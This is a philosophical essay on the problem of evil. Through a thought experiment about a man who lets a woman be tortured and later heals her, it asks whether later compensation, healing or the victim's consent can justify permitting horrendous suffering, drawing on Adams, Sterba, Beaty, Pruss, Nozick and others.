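Timpe and Cobb respond to the problem of understanding by suggesting that God may heal people after death so that those who couldn't make sense of their lives on earth can do so, in which case Adams would need no exceptions. They also think that God must defeat any suffering that could ruin a person's sense that her life is worthwhile, including some of the suffering that comes with disability.

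Timpe and Cobb use a distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes to say which disabilities they mean. On a *mere-difference* view, being disabled makes a person unusual but doesn't by itself make her worse off. On a *bad-difference* view, she would be worse off even in a society that fully accommodated her. Timpe and Cobb argue that if some disabilities are bad differences, God's goodness requires him to defeat the suffering that goes with them. They don't try to settle which view is right in general, but they are inclined to think that some cognitive disabilities are bad differences, because these can prevent people from thinking abstractly or understanding the consequences of their actions.

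Timpe and Cobb's conditional claim is easier to accept than the suggestion about healing. Someone who regards a cognitive disability as a mere difference may object that by healing it God would remove part of who the person was. The condition in their claim also seems narrower than their argument requires. A disabled person who suffers only because other people shut her out can still lose her sense that her life is worthwhile, so by Timpe and Cobb's own standard God should defeat that suffering too.

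Healing does seem necessary when a horror has destroyed someone's ability to understand her own life. If the men had broken Ruth's mind, someone would have had to heal it before anyone could help her find meaning in the three days.

### The logic of compensation

In *Ignorance, Instrumentality, Compensation, and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (2013) challenges an assumption shared by many theists and atheists, that God could have a good enough reason for permitting evils only if the evils were necessary to secure some great good or to prevent something at least as bad. Adams calls such reasons *instrumental*. One example is the claim that God permits torture because human freedom is valuable enough to justify it.

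Adams allows that God may have goals, but she finds it outrageous to say that they make his permission of horrors compatible with his goodness to the victims. In her view, a victim wants to know whether God is for her or against her. Even if God let the men torture Ruth because he values freedom, that doesn't show that he cares about her. He can show her that he does by what he makes of her life, including the three days.

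Adams calls this the logic of compensation. She uses "compensation" broadly, to cover healing after death and a closeness to God that eventually changes how victims see their horrors. This logic lets her disagree with sceptical theists, who say that God may have good reasons that humans know too little to grasp. She agrees that we can't supply the reasons, but she thinks Christians already know enough about what God has to give to understand how a victim's life could be a great good to that victim.

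Adams therefore doesn't claim that God needed the horrors, or that the later good justified him in permitting them. In a passage quoted in Experimental Theology's blog post *Christ and Horrors, Part 4* (2007), she goes further and calls talk of justifying God misleading because "God has no obligations to creatures". She argues that God is so much greater than his creatures that he stands outside the network of rights and duties that connects human beings. In *Horrors in theological context*, Adams traces this "size-gap" to the Book of Job and to medieval theologians. One of them, William of Ockham, said that God would do nothing wrong in damning those who loved him.

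If Ockham was right, we learn very little about God from hearing that he has done nothing wrong. Rogers objected that Adams's view makes it impossible to call God good in any meaningful sense, and that it removes the difference in value between Hitler and Mother Teresa. Adams replied that Hitler and Mother Teresa are very far apart when compared with each other, but that compared with God, even the most mature adult has the abilities of an infant. Chandra agrees with Adams that an enormous gap separates God from creatures, but argues that Augustine and Aquinas could deal with horrors without Adams's changes to Christian teaching on sin and morality.

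None of this gives Owen a reason for leaving the switch alone, though Adams can tell him what a better repair than his would look like. She accepts that adults are right to hold each other morally responsible, and Owen and Ruth are both adults. Even if his powers were much greater, he would still be a creature, and the gap Adams describes is between God and all creatures.

### Gleeson's objection

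D. Z. Phillips, a philosopher of religion, thought defending God with instrumental reasons was a moral failure, and Adams agreed. She also accepted that sceptical theists and others ignore what we already know about the moral reality of horrors to speculate about unknown ways of making sense of them. Gleeson (2015), in *On Letting Go of Theodicy*, argues that Adams's own position is open to the same criticisms, because she too looks past what horrors are like now to a time when the victims will see them as points of contact with God and stop wishing they had never happened.

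Gleeson thinks, as Phillips did, that God could be justified in creating a world with horrors only if this was necessary to avoid something worse. But God did not face such a hard choice. He could have created nothing, or a world with no life more sophisticated than plants, and either way there would have been no evil.

Joshua Thurow defended Adams, arguing that Gleeson's objections either fail or don't raise a distinct challenge to her view. In Adams's favor, she doesn't ask anyone to think that horrors are less bad than they seem. On her account, Ruth could be in heaven and still truthfully say that the torture was awful and that she should never have had to go through it. Adams uses Ruth's later attitude to explain how God could be good to Ruth in spite of the torture, not to argue that the torture was acceptable at the time.

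Gleeson's 2022 reply to Thurow includes the example of someone who tortures a person on Monday for the sake of greater goods. Gleeson thinks the torturer would need a change of heart, including remorse for the torture, to have a loving attitude to the victim afterwards. Owen didn't torture anyone, but he shows no remorse. He still thinks he was right to leave the switch alone, and he would presumably do the same if the men came back for Ruth. His kindness in the second week is real, but it gives her little assurance that he is for her in the way Adams has in mind.

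The example works less clearly against Adams's God. The person in the example uses horrors to achieve greater goods, and Adams doesn't say that God does this. On the other hand, believers don't usually think that God regrets how he made the world, so he can't offer a change of heart. Adams has to say that God loved the victims all along, even while he was permitting the horrors.

### Loving someone who let it happen

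John Bishop and Ken Perszyk argued in 2011 that this combination is impossible. Hoque, in *Enhanced Agency Theodicy*, discusses their argument as one of the main problems for theodicies that rely on the afterlife.

1. Theodicies of this kind say that God makes up for horrors by bringing the victims into a perfectly loving relationship with him.
2. On these theodicies, God contrives and sustains the conditions in which people suffer so that he can save them from those conditions, through this relationship and for its sake.
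3. Nobody can have a perfectly loving relationship with someone who has done that to her.
4. So God can't make up for the horrors in this way.

Bishop and Perszyk call this a *normatively relativised* version of the logical argument from evil. Step 3 depends on a judgment about what perfect love requires, so the argument shows a contradiction only to people who accept that judgment. But many will accept it. Suppose Owen had left Ruth in the cellar so that he could heal her afterwards and win her love. If she found out, she might keep her health and her fifty years, but it is hard to imagine her wanting to spend them with him.

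Adams could challenge step 2. She doesn't think that closeness to God requires horrors, so she doesn't have to say that God sustains horrors to bring people close to him. This removes the most sinister part of the story. But Owen actually left the switch alone for the men's sake, and Ruth would still have reason to hesitate.

Adams is also more willing than most theists to hold God responsible for evil. She rejects the argument that humans, not God, are responsible for its origin because God only allowed what they did. She even says that God set us up for horrors by creating us as vulnerable animals in a world where things are scarce or seem to be. This makes Bishop and Perszyk's question harder for her to answer than for someone who blames all evil on human freedom.

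Adams might appeal again to the size-gap. A small child can love her mother without holding her to the standards that apply between adults, and Adams compares people's relation to God to that of infants and toddlers to a parent. But she also describes God as wanting to help people grow up and become his lifelong friends, and as a lover who wants to experience what it is like to be the other person. The more the relationship resembles adult friendship, the more natural it is for a person to ask God why he did nothing. The example of the child who has heart surgery doesn't remove the difficulty, since the mother could give a good answer to that question once the child was old enough to understand.

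Hoque responds to Bishop and Perszyk by giving up the idea that loving union with God is the good that explains evil. He thinks the problem comes from Christian ideas about love, sin and redemption. In his theodicy, a benevolent God aims to bring about as much moral goodness as possible. The good God aims at is a future "realm of enhanced agency", where people with bodies and free, good wills can use their abilities to the full. Hoque argues that this realm can arise only from a world like ours, in which people are naturally good but can become bad through their choices. He thinks his theodicy may fit Muslim belief better than Christian belief.

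This does avoid the argument, because Hoque doesn't say that victims receive a perfectly loving relationship with the one who sustained their suffering. But he also can't use the good that Adams relied on to defeat horrors. He relies instead on an instrumental reason of the kind she rejected, and he has to show that an all-powerful God needed a world like ours to produce people with free and good wills. That purpose might require wrongdoing without requiring three days of torture. Ruth may find it easier to accept a benevolent God than one who claims to love her perfectly, but she can still ask why a benevolent God didn't stop the men who held her in the cellar.

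## Whether victims would choose prevention, and what their later consent shows

Ruth told her friend that her life had been wonderful, but nobody asked her whether Owen should have pressed the switch. She suffered for his decision, so her answer ought to matter. Owen's defender may hope that anyone healed so well would accept what happened. James Sterba thinks that victims would prefer prevention to even the best repair, and he uses this to argue that God does not exist.

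### Sterba's three requirements

Sterba, in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?*, asks only about the last stage of a wrong, when the wrongdoer is about to impose its consequences on the victim. He grants that God might have reason to let people imagine terrible acts, plan them and even begin them, and to let minor wrongs run their course. For the worst consequences he proposes three requirements, which apply to human beings as well as to God. Slightly shortened, they are:

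1. Prevent significant and especially horrendous evil consequences of immoral actions when you can easily do so without violating anyone's rights.
2. Do not permit such consequences simply to provide people with goods they would morally prefer not to have.
3. Do not permit such consequences in order to provide goods to which people have no right, when there are countless morally unobjectionable ways of providing them.

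Sterba regards these three requirements as the minimal core of the *Pauline Principle*, the rule that one should never do evil so that good may come of it. Ekstrom (2021), in *God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom*, reports that Sterba allows exceptions to the wider rule for evils that are trivial, easily reparable, or the only way to prevent far greater harm to innocent people. The three requirements contain no exception for reparable harm, so they still bind Owen, who can repair almost anything easily. If they contained one, an agent could permit more suffering the better it became at healing.

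The requirements rely on two distinctions. First-order goods, such as freedom from assault, don't depend on anyone's having done wrong, while second-order goods, such as medical care after an assault, do. Sterba also separates goods to which people have a right from goods to which they don't. Together the distinctions give four kinds of good, all of which are present in Ruth's case. Owen can't cite any of them as his reason for permitting the torture, because one requirement rules out each kind.

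| | Goods people have a right to | Other goods |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Freedom from assault (requirement 1) | Fifty exceptionally good years (requirement 3) |
| Second-order | Medical care after the torture (requirement 2) | A friend's chance to comfort Ruth (requirement 2) |

Once the men have tortured Ruth, she has a right to treatment. But Sterba thinks she would have preferred that anyone who could easily have stopped the torture had done so, so that she never needed treatment. An agent who could easily do either therefore owes her prevention first. Sterba also puts prevention ahead of the goods that other people get from her suffering. A decent friend would rather she had never needed comforting, and even the two men, if they ever repented, would wish that someone had stopped them.

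Compensation is a second-order good, since nobody can compensate Ruth for something that didn't happen. Pruss (2023), in *Gratuitous evil and compensation*, shows how this could make every evil look useful. Suppose an evil counts as pointless only if there is no equal or greater good that God could obtain only by permitting that evil or something at least as bad. Receiving a great gift *as compensation* is a great good that God can give only if the evil occurs, so by this test no evil that God compensates generously is pointless. Pruss sees that God could give the same thing as a plain gift, which seems just as good. He considers a reply on which the two kinds of giving can't be compared, so that mere compensation would be enough for a theodicy. He thinks there is something to this idea but isn't comfortable with the conclusion. Sterba's second requirement suggests a reason for the discomfort,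 since Ruth would surely rather have the fifty years as a present than as compensation.

Ekstrom asks what "morally prefer" means. If it means what victims actually prefer, the second requirement has exceptions, because some people value what they suffered. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, whom one of Sterba's critics quotes, blessed the prison where he came to think that life is for the maturing of the soul. But the phrase might instead mean what people have good moral reason to prefer. Sterba seems to intend this, since he argues that nobody needs such goods to live a decent life or to be friends with God, so good people wouldn't want them if a victim had to suffer for them.

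On the second reading, his claim is convincing about Ruth's friend, who would be profiting from her pain. It is less convincing about Ruth herself, who may decide in old age that her suffering was worth it to her. But no one who heard her during the torture could have doubted what she preferred.

William Hasker objects that a God who always followed these requirements would be running a "moral kindergarten", in which nothing people did could turn out very badly. Sterba (2021), in *Sixteen Contributors*, a reply to a symposium on his book, imagines a bystander who watches kidnappers pull a small boy into a car. She could scream or pull him away, but does nothing because she expects God to step in. Many miles later, police stop the car for a broken tail light and free the boy, who is terrified but alive. God has prevented the horror but left a lesser harm, for which the bystander is responsible.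 Sterba thinks God should prevent the lesser harm too, but the example shows that people would still have serious choices if God prevented horrors.

### What eternity could make up for

Sterba compares God with an ideally just and powerful state, which protects its citizens from assault. Beaty (2021) replied that a head of state has only a few years in which to do right by people, while God has all eternity to compensate them. He also denied that paying compensation implies guilt. A generous employer may give an injured worker paid leave even though neither was at fault. But unlike Owen, this employer didn't knowingly let the accident happen.

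In *Sixteen Contributors*, Sterba answered that not even an eternal future would be enough, for three reasons:

- If God returned victims to exactly the state they were in before, they would still have lost time and opportunities. It may not even be possible to return them to that state, since not even God, it would seem, can erase the past.
- God could and should have given them any good that doesn't depend on the horror without permitting the horror.
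- They would rather that God had prevented the horror than receive any good that does depend on it.

Lost time seems the weakest of these complaints if life never ends. Ruth may have missed her sister's wedding while she was in the cellar, and she can never get that day back, but she would still have endless time. She can still complain that the men tortured her, which will be true however long she lives.

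In a second paper, from 2023, Beaty distinguishes *ideal* compensation, which gives back exactly the goods the person lost, from *sufficient* compensation, which gives goods that satisfy the person with respect to that loss. A logger who loses a limb and receives a large insurance settlement hasn't had ideal compensation, but the settlement may be sufficient for his present and future good. Similarly, Beaty might make up for missing a holiday with a relative because of work by doing something else they enjoy. In a published response to the journal's reviewers, he concedes that God's compensation is not clearly ideal, because people can't fully recover lost time and opportunities, but he thinks nobody can blame God for failing to do the impossible.

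Sterba told Beaty in an email that this makes God like Dickens's Scrooge, whom nobody would call perfectly good merely because he changed his ways near the end of his life. The comparison isn't exact, because Scrooge had a change of heart and Beaty's God intends to compensate people from the start. But this difference hardly helps God, because an agent who plans the repair in advance already knows what he is going to let happen.

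Sterba has since answered a second symposium, and *Do We Now Have a Logical Argument from Evil?* (2024) reprints its papers. According to the book's summary, he has changed his argument in several ways but kept his main conclusion.

### What "sufficient" would have to mean

Beaty's definition sets a standard for compensation. The logger's settlement may leave him with no further claim on his employer. But if a foreman noticed the saw slipping and said nothing, the settlement wouldn't show that the foreman was right to keep quiet. Beaty's work gave him a reason to miss the holiday, and the later outing dealt with the disappointment. Had he stayed away for no reason, the same outing would have been an apology. Beaty seems to accept that compensating for a harm is different from justifying it, since he presumes that God has justifying reasons distinct from his ability to compensate.

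Pruss gives compensation a larger role. In a 2014 blog post, he imagines a well-off archer about to take the last shot of her Olympic career, with a gold medal depending on it. She sees a vicious dog attacking Pruss, who is terrified of dogs, in the stands. She could painlessly kill the dog with her arrow, and nobody can stop it any other way, but she would lose the medal. The medal alone isn't worth his suffering. But she knows that he will have no permanent injury and that she can pay him enough to make him much better off, "both by my own lights and objectively", than if he had been neither bitten nor paid. She shoots at the target, wins and pays him. Pruss thinks she did nothing wrong. He would accept the bite if the money paid off the rest of his mortgage, though not if it paid off only half of it.

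Some invented figures show why the case is persuasive. Suppose the bite harms Pruss by 100 and the cheque benefits him by 150, while the medal benefits the archer by 60 and the cheque costs her 50.

| | Pruss | Archer |
|---|---|---|
| She kills the dog and pays nothing | 0 | 0 |
| She lets it bite him and pays | 50 | 10 |
| She kills the dog and pays anyway | 150 | −50 |

The last row has the largest total, as we would expect from the earlier comparison of gifts. But the archer doesn't owe Pruss a mortgage, so the natural comparison is between the middle row and the top one, and both the archer and Pruss do better in the middle row. The case looks like a trade they would have agreed to if there had been time to discuss it.

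This suggests that compensation could make permission right only if the victim would have accepted it beforehand, knowing what else she could expect from the agent. The agent would also need something to lose by preventing the harm, or there would be nothing to trade. Satisfying the victim afterwards isn't enough. If Pruss had said that he wouldn't accept a dog bite for any money, the archer should have shot the dog, even if she had correctly predicted that he would enjoy the money once he had it.

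The baseline also depends on who the agent is. Strangers may count as compensation what they would otherwise have kept for themselves, but someone who loves the victim can't. A father who could easily pay his daughter's mortgage and means to make her happy can't treat the money as compensation for a dog bite. God, as Beaty describes him, is much more like the father. If he would give Ruth his friendship anyway, it can't count as compensation for the torture.

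Pruss adds a version in which a very rich archer pays in advance. She knows that dogs sometimes bite people in one part of the stadium, so she sends everyone there a large enough cheque, and during the competition she doesn't think about the dogs. He finds this justifiable too. That seems right only if the people accepted the money as payment for the risk. If it was a gift, they can rightly keep it and still expect help when a dog attacks.

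Owen's case is not a trade, because he had nothing of his own to lose and never made Ruth an offer. He could have asked her whether she would accept torture in return for good years. She might have refused any number of them, since the torture was meant to destroy the mind with which she would enjoy them.

### Three kinds of consent

People use "consent" for at least three things, and only one of them is an agreement made before the event.

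**Actual prior consent** can change what other people may do. Suppose Ruth had volunteered for a course that trains soldiers to resist interrogation. If she understood what would happen and was free to refuse, an instructor who kept the door shut for the first hour wouldn't have wronged her. But her consent lasts only until she withdraws it. If she asked to stop in the second hour, Owen couldn't justify continuing by citing what she signed that morning. Philosophers disagree about whether a promise to give up the right to stop would bind her. Such a promise could at most answer her own complaint, and Owen might still have other reasons to end the session, such as the harm it was doing to the people running it.

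**Hypothetical consent** is what a person would agree to if asked. Surgeons rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient who will die if they wait. It permits them to act because the patient can't answer, and it should reflect what she cares about, so they may not give a blood transfusion to someone they know would refuse one. If she is awake and refuses, they can't overrule her by claiming that she would agree if she were wiser. The archer can perhaps rely on hypothetical consent, because the dog leaves no time to ask. Owen can't, because Ruth was awake for three days and wanted to get out.

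**Later acceptance** is a victim's attitude after the harm. Ruth can release Owen from apologising or paying her anything more, and she can become his friend. But none of this implies that he acted rightly, as Maitzen observed about forgiveness. Her acceptance also couldn't have permitted him to leave the switch alone, because it didn't exist yet. On the first day, he could at most predict that she would accept his decision.

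Such predictions do sometimes justify what people do. A man who wakes his sister at four in the morning to see an eclipse may rely on her being glad later. But his case differs from the torture in that waking her does little harm, she can easily refuse to get up, and he cannot show her the eclipse any other way.

### Endorsing the bargain on reflection

Some theists hold that victims must be able to approve of their lives. William Alston, whom Beaty quotes, held that any plan God would carry out must provide each person with a life that is good on balance. In an essay first published in 1991, Alston added that the person must eventually be able to see that her life as a whole is good for her. A stronger condition would be that God may let someone suffer only if she would endorse the whole bargain after reflecting on it.

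Ruth already meets Alston's own condition, because she sees that her life is good. Whether she would endorse the bargain depends on what we tell her about it. If the choice was between the torture followed by fifty good years and an ordinary life with neither, she might accept after careful thought. If she hears that Owen could have pressed the switch and still given her the fifty years, it is difficult to see what she would be endorsing. She should take that fact into account, since it matters most to whether he treated her well. So the stronger condition rules out far more than Alston's does, because many people could come to see their lives as good without thinking that anyone was right to let them suffer.

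*In Answer to the Pauline Principle* (2022) offers a more careful argument from consent. Sterba doubted the idea that victims might consent retrospectively in heaven, because letting them suffer seems to violate the Pauline Principle. The paper objects that we can't know that God has violated the principle until we know whether victims would consent, because if they do, nobody has used them for other people's purposes against their will. It argues that victims could reasonably accept their suffering if God had no other way to secure some greater good or prevent a greater evil, and if he also gave them heavenly comforts.

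The paper includes a good example of why the comforts aren't enough. A parent stands by, out of indifference, while his child suffers terrible pain. When she is grown up, he invites her to live rent-free in his mansion in Los Angeles. She may reasonably refuse to accept what he did and may not even want to live with him. The paper thereby gives up the claim that repair justifies permission, since the mansion, like Maitzen's lollipop, is no reason for having stood by.

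The paper proposes that God's reason for permitting horrors is a kind of freedom. If God stopped every attempt at a horrendous wrong, people would eventually learn that such attempts never succeed. They could then no longer seriously intend one, just as children who have jumped off enough walls can no longer intend to fly. Being able to choose between great good and great evil may be valuable. But this reason counts only against a policy of always preventing horrors. If Owen had opened one cellar door, the two men would have learned only that someone had caught them.

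Consent answers the complaint that God sacrificed Ruth for other people, because she agrees that the good was worth what she went through. The paper counts victims as consenting to whatever they would find reasonably acceptable with adequate information, so their consent is hypothetical, even if some of them express it later. Unlike a surgeon, who has to guess what an unconscious patient would want, God would know, and it is unclear why he couldn't ask people beforehand. A defender might say that asking would spoil the good, for instance because people who had agreed to a real danger in advance could not still face it as real.

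The paper claims only that victims *might* accept their suffering, and admits that people who haven't been through horrors are badly placed to judge whether victims would. That possibility is enough to answer Sterba if he argues that God and horrors can't both exist. Owen needs a stronger claim, because he can't defend himself by saying that Ruth might agree with him.

### Being glad of what was wrong

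Suppose, though, that Owen could be certain Ruth would be glad. People commonly reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. This is often sensible, as when someone makes herself go to a dull but useful appointment. But the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues in a 2009 article that such reasoning can fail even when the person is right that she will be glad and her gladness will be reasonable.

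One of her cases concerns parents deciding whether to have their baby's deafness cured. They could reason that if they don't, they will come to love the child he grows into, whose life and character his deafness will have shaped, and won't wish he had been different. This may be true, but they will feel this way because they love a particular person, and that doesn't show that leaving him deaf was the better choice when he was a baby. If they had cured him, they would have loved the child he became and been just as glad of their choice.

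In an earlier article, Harman discussed a woman who becomes pregnant through rape and raises the child. The woman may be glad on the whole about her life because it includes her child, and still hate the rape. The rapist still wronged her, and anyone who could have stopped him should have.

The same distinction weakens several of the examples that defenders of compensation rely on. Beaty describes Thomas Broderick, a Second World War paratrooper who rose too high in his foxhole and lost his sight to a bullet through the temple. Broderick would rather not have been shot, but Beaty reads the story as showing that his later life was so rich that he did not wish his blindness away. If he felt that way, it was reasonable, because his blindness had led him to people and work he loved. But a comrade who saw him rising and could have pulled him down should have done so, even knowing how well Broderick's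 life would turn out.

Jerry Walls, another contributor to the symposium, uses a broader argument of Hasker's, that if I am glad that I and the people I love exist, I must be glad of the main course of history, horrors included, since we owe our existence to it. Walls suggests that this should trouble us less if God will compensate the victims. Sterba replies that compensating for a wrong "never excuses anyone from acting wrongly in the first place". Harman explains how both sides can be partly right. Someone may reasonably be glad of the world that contains her children and still believe that the people who could have prevented its horrors were wrong not to.

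Later gladness is better evidence for a choice when the other choice would not also have led to it. A patient who is glad that her doctors pressured her into an operation would have died without it. Ruth, by contrast, would have been glad of her life either way. If Owen had pressed the switch and then given her the fifty years, she would have grown attached to those years too, so her contentment gives him no reason to prefer the choice he made.

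### When the healer shapes the answer

Owen also affected Ruth's attitude directly, since she remembers the torture without fear because he healed her. Her opinion still has some value, because terror distorts judgement too, and a woman who has recovered from it may see more clearly than one who hasn't. But Owen healed the person who would judge him, and he could have gone further by treating her anger at him as another symptom and removing it, or by erasing her memory of the switch. Maitzen's example of drugs that take away the wish to complain is a crude version of this.

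The effect on her testimony is easy to calculate. Suppose a friend begins by thinking there is a 10 percent chance that Owen was justified. She believes that a recovered and well-informed victim would accept his decision 90 percent of the time if he was justified and 20 percent of the time if he wasn't. When Ruth says that she accepts it, the friend should raise her estimate to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27, or about 33 percent.

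Now suppose the friend learns that Owen adjusted Ruth's mind so that she would accept his decision whatever he had done. Both chances become 100 percent, and the estimate goes back to

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 10 percent.

Ruth says the same thing in both cases, and she may be equally sincere. In the second case, the friend learns from her words only that Owen is good at adjusting minds.

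An agent who can choose the victims can produce the same result without altering anyone's mind. *In Answer to the Pauline Principle* suggests that God, who may know what each person would freely do in any situation, could let horrors happen only to people who would one day consent to them. Then nobody would suffer who would forever reject the reason for it. But suppose Owen had such foresight and held switches for a hundred cellars. He could open the doors of people who bear grudges and leave the forgiving ones inside. Every victim would later give genuine consent, but Owen would already have chosen to let them suffer because they were forgiving.

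Ruth's acceptance is only a sign of good treatment unless she knows about the switch and about the life she could have had without the torture. It would show more if someone other than Owen had healed her, and if her home and health did not depend on staying on good terms with him. Even then, she can say that she has made her peace with the past because she loves the life that followed it. Asking her what Owen should do if the men come back is a better test of whether she endorses his decision. If she tells him to press the switch, she has accepted her life without accepting his reason for leaving her in the cellar.

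## Compensation for harm in ethics and law

Compensation can sometimes make it permissible to impose a loss on someone without their consent. A government may take a family's house for a railway against their will if it pays them what the house is worth, and many people think this does the family no wrong. No court would let the two men pay for Ruth's three days in the cellar on the same terms. Lawyers and philosophers have tried to explain the difference, and their explanations matter for Owen because his defender treats the torture more like the taking of the house.

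### Rights with a price

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, call the law's choice between conflicting interests an *entitlement*. If Taney likes noise and his neighbour Marshall likes silence, the law has to entitle one of them to have his way. It also has to protect the entitlement, which it can do in three ways:

- Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse.
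- Under a *liability rule*, others may take or destroy it if they pay a value that a public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more.
- Under an *inalienability rule*, the holder may not sell it, at least in some circumstances.

The same house can be protected by all three kinds of rule. Marshall has to buy Taney's house on Taney's terms (a property rule), the government can take it by paying its assessed value (a liability rule), and Taney can't validly sell it while he is drunk (an inalienability rule). Liability rules are most useful where bargaining beforehand is impractical. A driver can't negotiate with every pedestrian she might hit, so the law lets her drive and may make her pay if she injures someone.

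Owen's defender in effect puts Ruth's claim to his help under a liability rule, but the owners in the railway case have protections that Ruth didn't. The government usually has to show that the railway serves a public purpose, as well as being willing to pay. If the owners dispute the compensation, a court can set it. Owen judged the purpose and set the compensation himself, and he told Ruth about neither. He also can't say that bargaining was impractical, since he knew where she was for three days.

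Under the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, no exceptional circumstances can justify torture, and a separate article requires states to give victims redress. Providing redress fulfils that duty but does not exempt a state from the ban.

Calabresi and Melamed also use their scheme to explain why the law punishes thieves instead of just charging them for what they took. If a thief only had to pay an assessed value, he could turn any property rule into a liability rule whenever he liked, and owners would lose the power to refuse. But the scheme doesn't determine which rights ought to have a price. Calabresi and Melamed mention economic efficiency, the distribution of wealth and "other justice reasons", and admit that it is hard to know what belongs under the last heading.

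### Crossing a boundary and paying

Robert Nozick (1974) tried to say more about those reasons in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. He pictures a person's rights as a line around her, and asks why others may not cross it without her consent if they compensate her fully. By full compensation he means enough to make her no worse off than she would have been without the crossing. That amount may depend on when we ask her. If we wait until some of the hurt has healed, she will settle for less, and that would encourage people to cross. Owen's defender also waits, asking Ruth near the end of her life, when she remembers the torture without fear.

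Nozick's first reason for prohibition is that full compensation divides the benefits of exchange unfairly. Suppose you would sell a tree in your garden for as little as $2,000, and your neighbour would pay up to $10,000 to cut it down for the view. If you bargained, you might agree on any price in between. If he may cut it down first and then compensate you fully, you get $2,000 and he keeps the whole $8,000 benefit. The law could make him pay the price you would have agreed on, but the only reliable way to discover that price is to let you both negotiate.

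This reason has little force against Owen, who gained nothing from the torture and gave Ruth far more than the minimum. The second reason, fear, applies to him better. Someone who hears that a man broke his arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think the man was lucky. But if a stranger told her that he might break her arm next month, and would pay her $2,000 if he did, she would spend the month afraid. Offering $500 more than full compensation would not calm her. Few people would worry much if warned that someone might borrow their car and pay for the inconvenience.

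If a society permitted assault with compensation, many people who were never assaulted would still fear it, and no particular attacker would owe them compensation for that fear. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding such acts, even if every actual victim ends up satisfied. Paying victims to keep quiet wouldn't prevent this fear, because people would still know that assault was permitted and would have no way to estimate their risk.

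He also considers deterrence. Let *p* be the chance of catching an offender, G what he gains from the act, C the compensation, D the personal cost to him of arrest and trial, and E the expense of catching and trying him. Deterrence looks unlikely when

*p* × (C + D + E) < (1 − *p*) × G.

If the offender gains $3,000, the three costs total $4,000 and the chance of catching him is one in four, he expects to pay $1,000 and gain $2,250. The law adds penalties because compensation alone would leave people with reason to offend. This argument doesn't apply to an agent who always pays, as Owen did, but people would still be afraid. If everyone in Ruth's town knew that Owen left people in cellars and healed them later, they would still lock their doors.

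Owen might also remove the town's fear, and Nozick recognizes that this is a weak point in his explanation. He says that if people brought up among random assaults learned to tolerate the risk, fear would not explain very deeply why we forbid assault. Relying on other people's fear is also backwards, because the town fears the cellar for what happens to the person in it. Calming the town with a drug would do nothing for her.

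Nozick's remark that fear is not "global" is more useful. He means that people can fear part of a package even when they judge the whole package good. Step 3 of the argument for Owen depends only on the value of the whole package. People who dread a broken arm despite the cheque aren't necessarily wrong about the total. They may understand that they will come out ahead, but they still have to go through having the arm broken.

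Nozick gives several more reasons, among them that a system that lets people cross others' boundaries and pay afterwards uses people as means, exposes their plans to arbitrary disruption, and can't cover injuries for which no compensation is possible. But he doesn't want to forbid every crossing without prior consent. He thinks people may sometimes go ahead and pay afterwards when the victim can't be identified beforehand or reached at a reasonable cost, provided people wouldn't fear the act despite the promise of payment. Ruth's torture meets neither condition.

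All of this concerns people who cross boundaries, and Owen crossed none. Nozick says the question of prohibiting an act arises only if it crosses someone's boundary, however much it lowers other people's well-being. His arguments show that the men could not have made their acts permissible by offering compensation. To use these arguments against Owen, we have to add that Ruth had a claim to his help. Maitzen would accept this, and it fits most ordinary moral thinking.

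### Other means, or other ends

Nozick leaves open which injuries are beyond compensation. Robert Goodin gives one answer in *Theories of compensation* (2010), a chapter based on a 1989 article. He says that the moral function of compensation is to right what would otherwise count as wrongful injuries. This seems to help Owen, but Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation and thinks one of them is much less able to right such injuries.

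*Means-replacing* compensation gives people an equivalent way of pursuing the ends they already had. A man who loses a leg can still walk to work with an artificial one, and a blind scholar can go on studying with recorded books. *Ends-displacing* compensation gives people something else to enjoy, leaving them as satisfied as they would have been without the loss, but with a different life. Goodin's example is a Mediterranean cruise for someone whose relative has died. The cruise may cheer her up, but it doesn't help her do anything she had hoped to do with the person she lost.

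Compensation can replace what a person has lost or give her different sources of satisfaction. She could rate her life equally highly after either kind, so a measure of well-being alone can't distinguish them. Goodin thinks the second kind is inferior because people organise their lives around particular projects and relationships, and have reason to object when others swap these for something else. So a government can't defend a policy that will destroy something irreplaceable merely by promising to make the victims happy in other ways. It has a much better case when it can replace what they lose.

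*The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article about small island states whose people may lose their homeland, uses the distinction between replacing people's means and displacing their ends to argue that neither kind of compensation can make up for some losses. It holds that a homeland has historical, personal and sacred value, and that no other territory can take its place. Replacing the means is then inadequate or impossible, and offering people different ends to pursue may be inappropriate and even add to the harm.

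Owen's repair included both kinds of compensation. By restoring Ruth's mind and health, he gave her back the means she had before, which is better than replacing them with equivalents. If she had planned to be a cellist and can still play, she has lost only the three days from that plan. The fifty good years may have served her old ends or given her new ones, depending on how much Owen arranged and how much he left to her. Owen therefore fares better under Goodin's distinction than most people who pay compensation.

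However, the end that mattered most to Ruth in the cellar was to stop the pain. Neither health in the second week nor friendship in the thirtieth year serves that end. Opening the door would have served it, but by the time Owen offered anything, it was too late. When property is damaged, by contrast, the owner's ends usually survive and can wait for a replacement.

### The falling gold

Goodin's distinction concerns what the victim receives, while Seana Shiffrin, in a 1999 article on wrongful life and the significance of harm, asks what kind of good could justify harming someone without consent. She imagines a wealthy man on one island who wants to enrich the already comfortable people of another. He can't visit or communicate with them, so he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth five million dollars. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks the arm of a man Shiffrin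 calls Unlucky. If it had missed, it would have landed at his feet.

Shiffrin thinks that Wealthy wronged Unlucky, even if Unlucky agrees that he is better off on the whole with the gold and the broken arm than with neither. Unlucky might not have agreed to the risk, and Wealthy owes him an apology and perhaps the cost of treating his arm, although Unlucky could easily pay for that himself. By contrast, a rescuer who has to break an unconscious man's arm to save him from greater injury acts permissibly, even though the man can't consent either.

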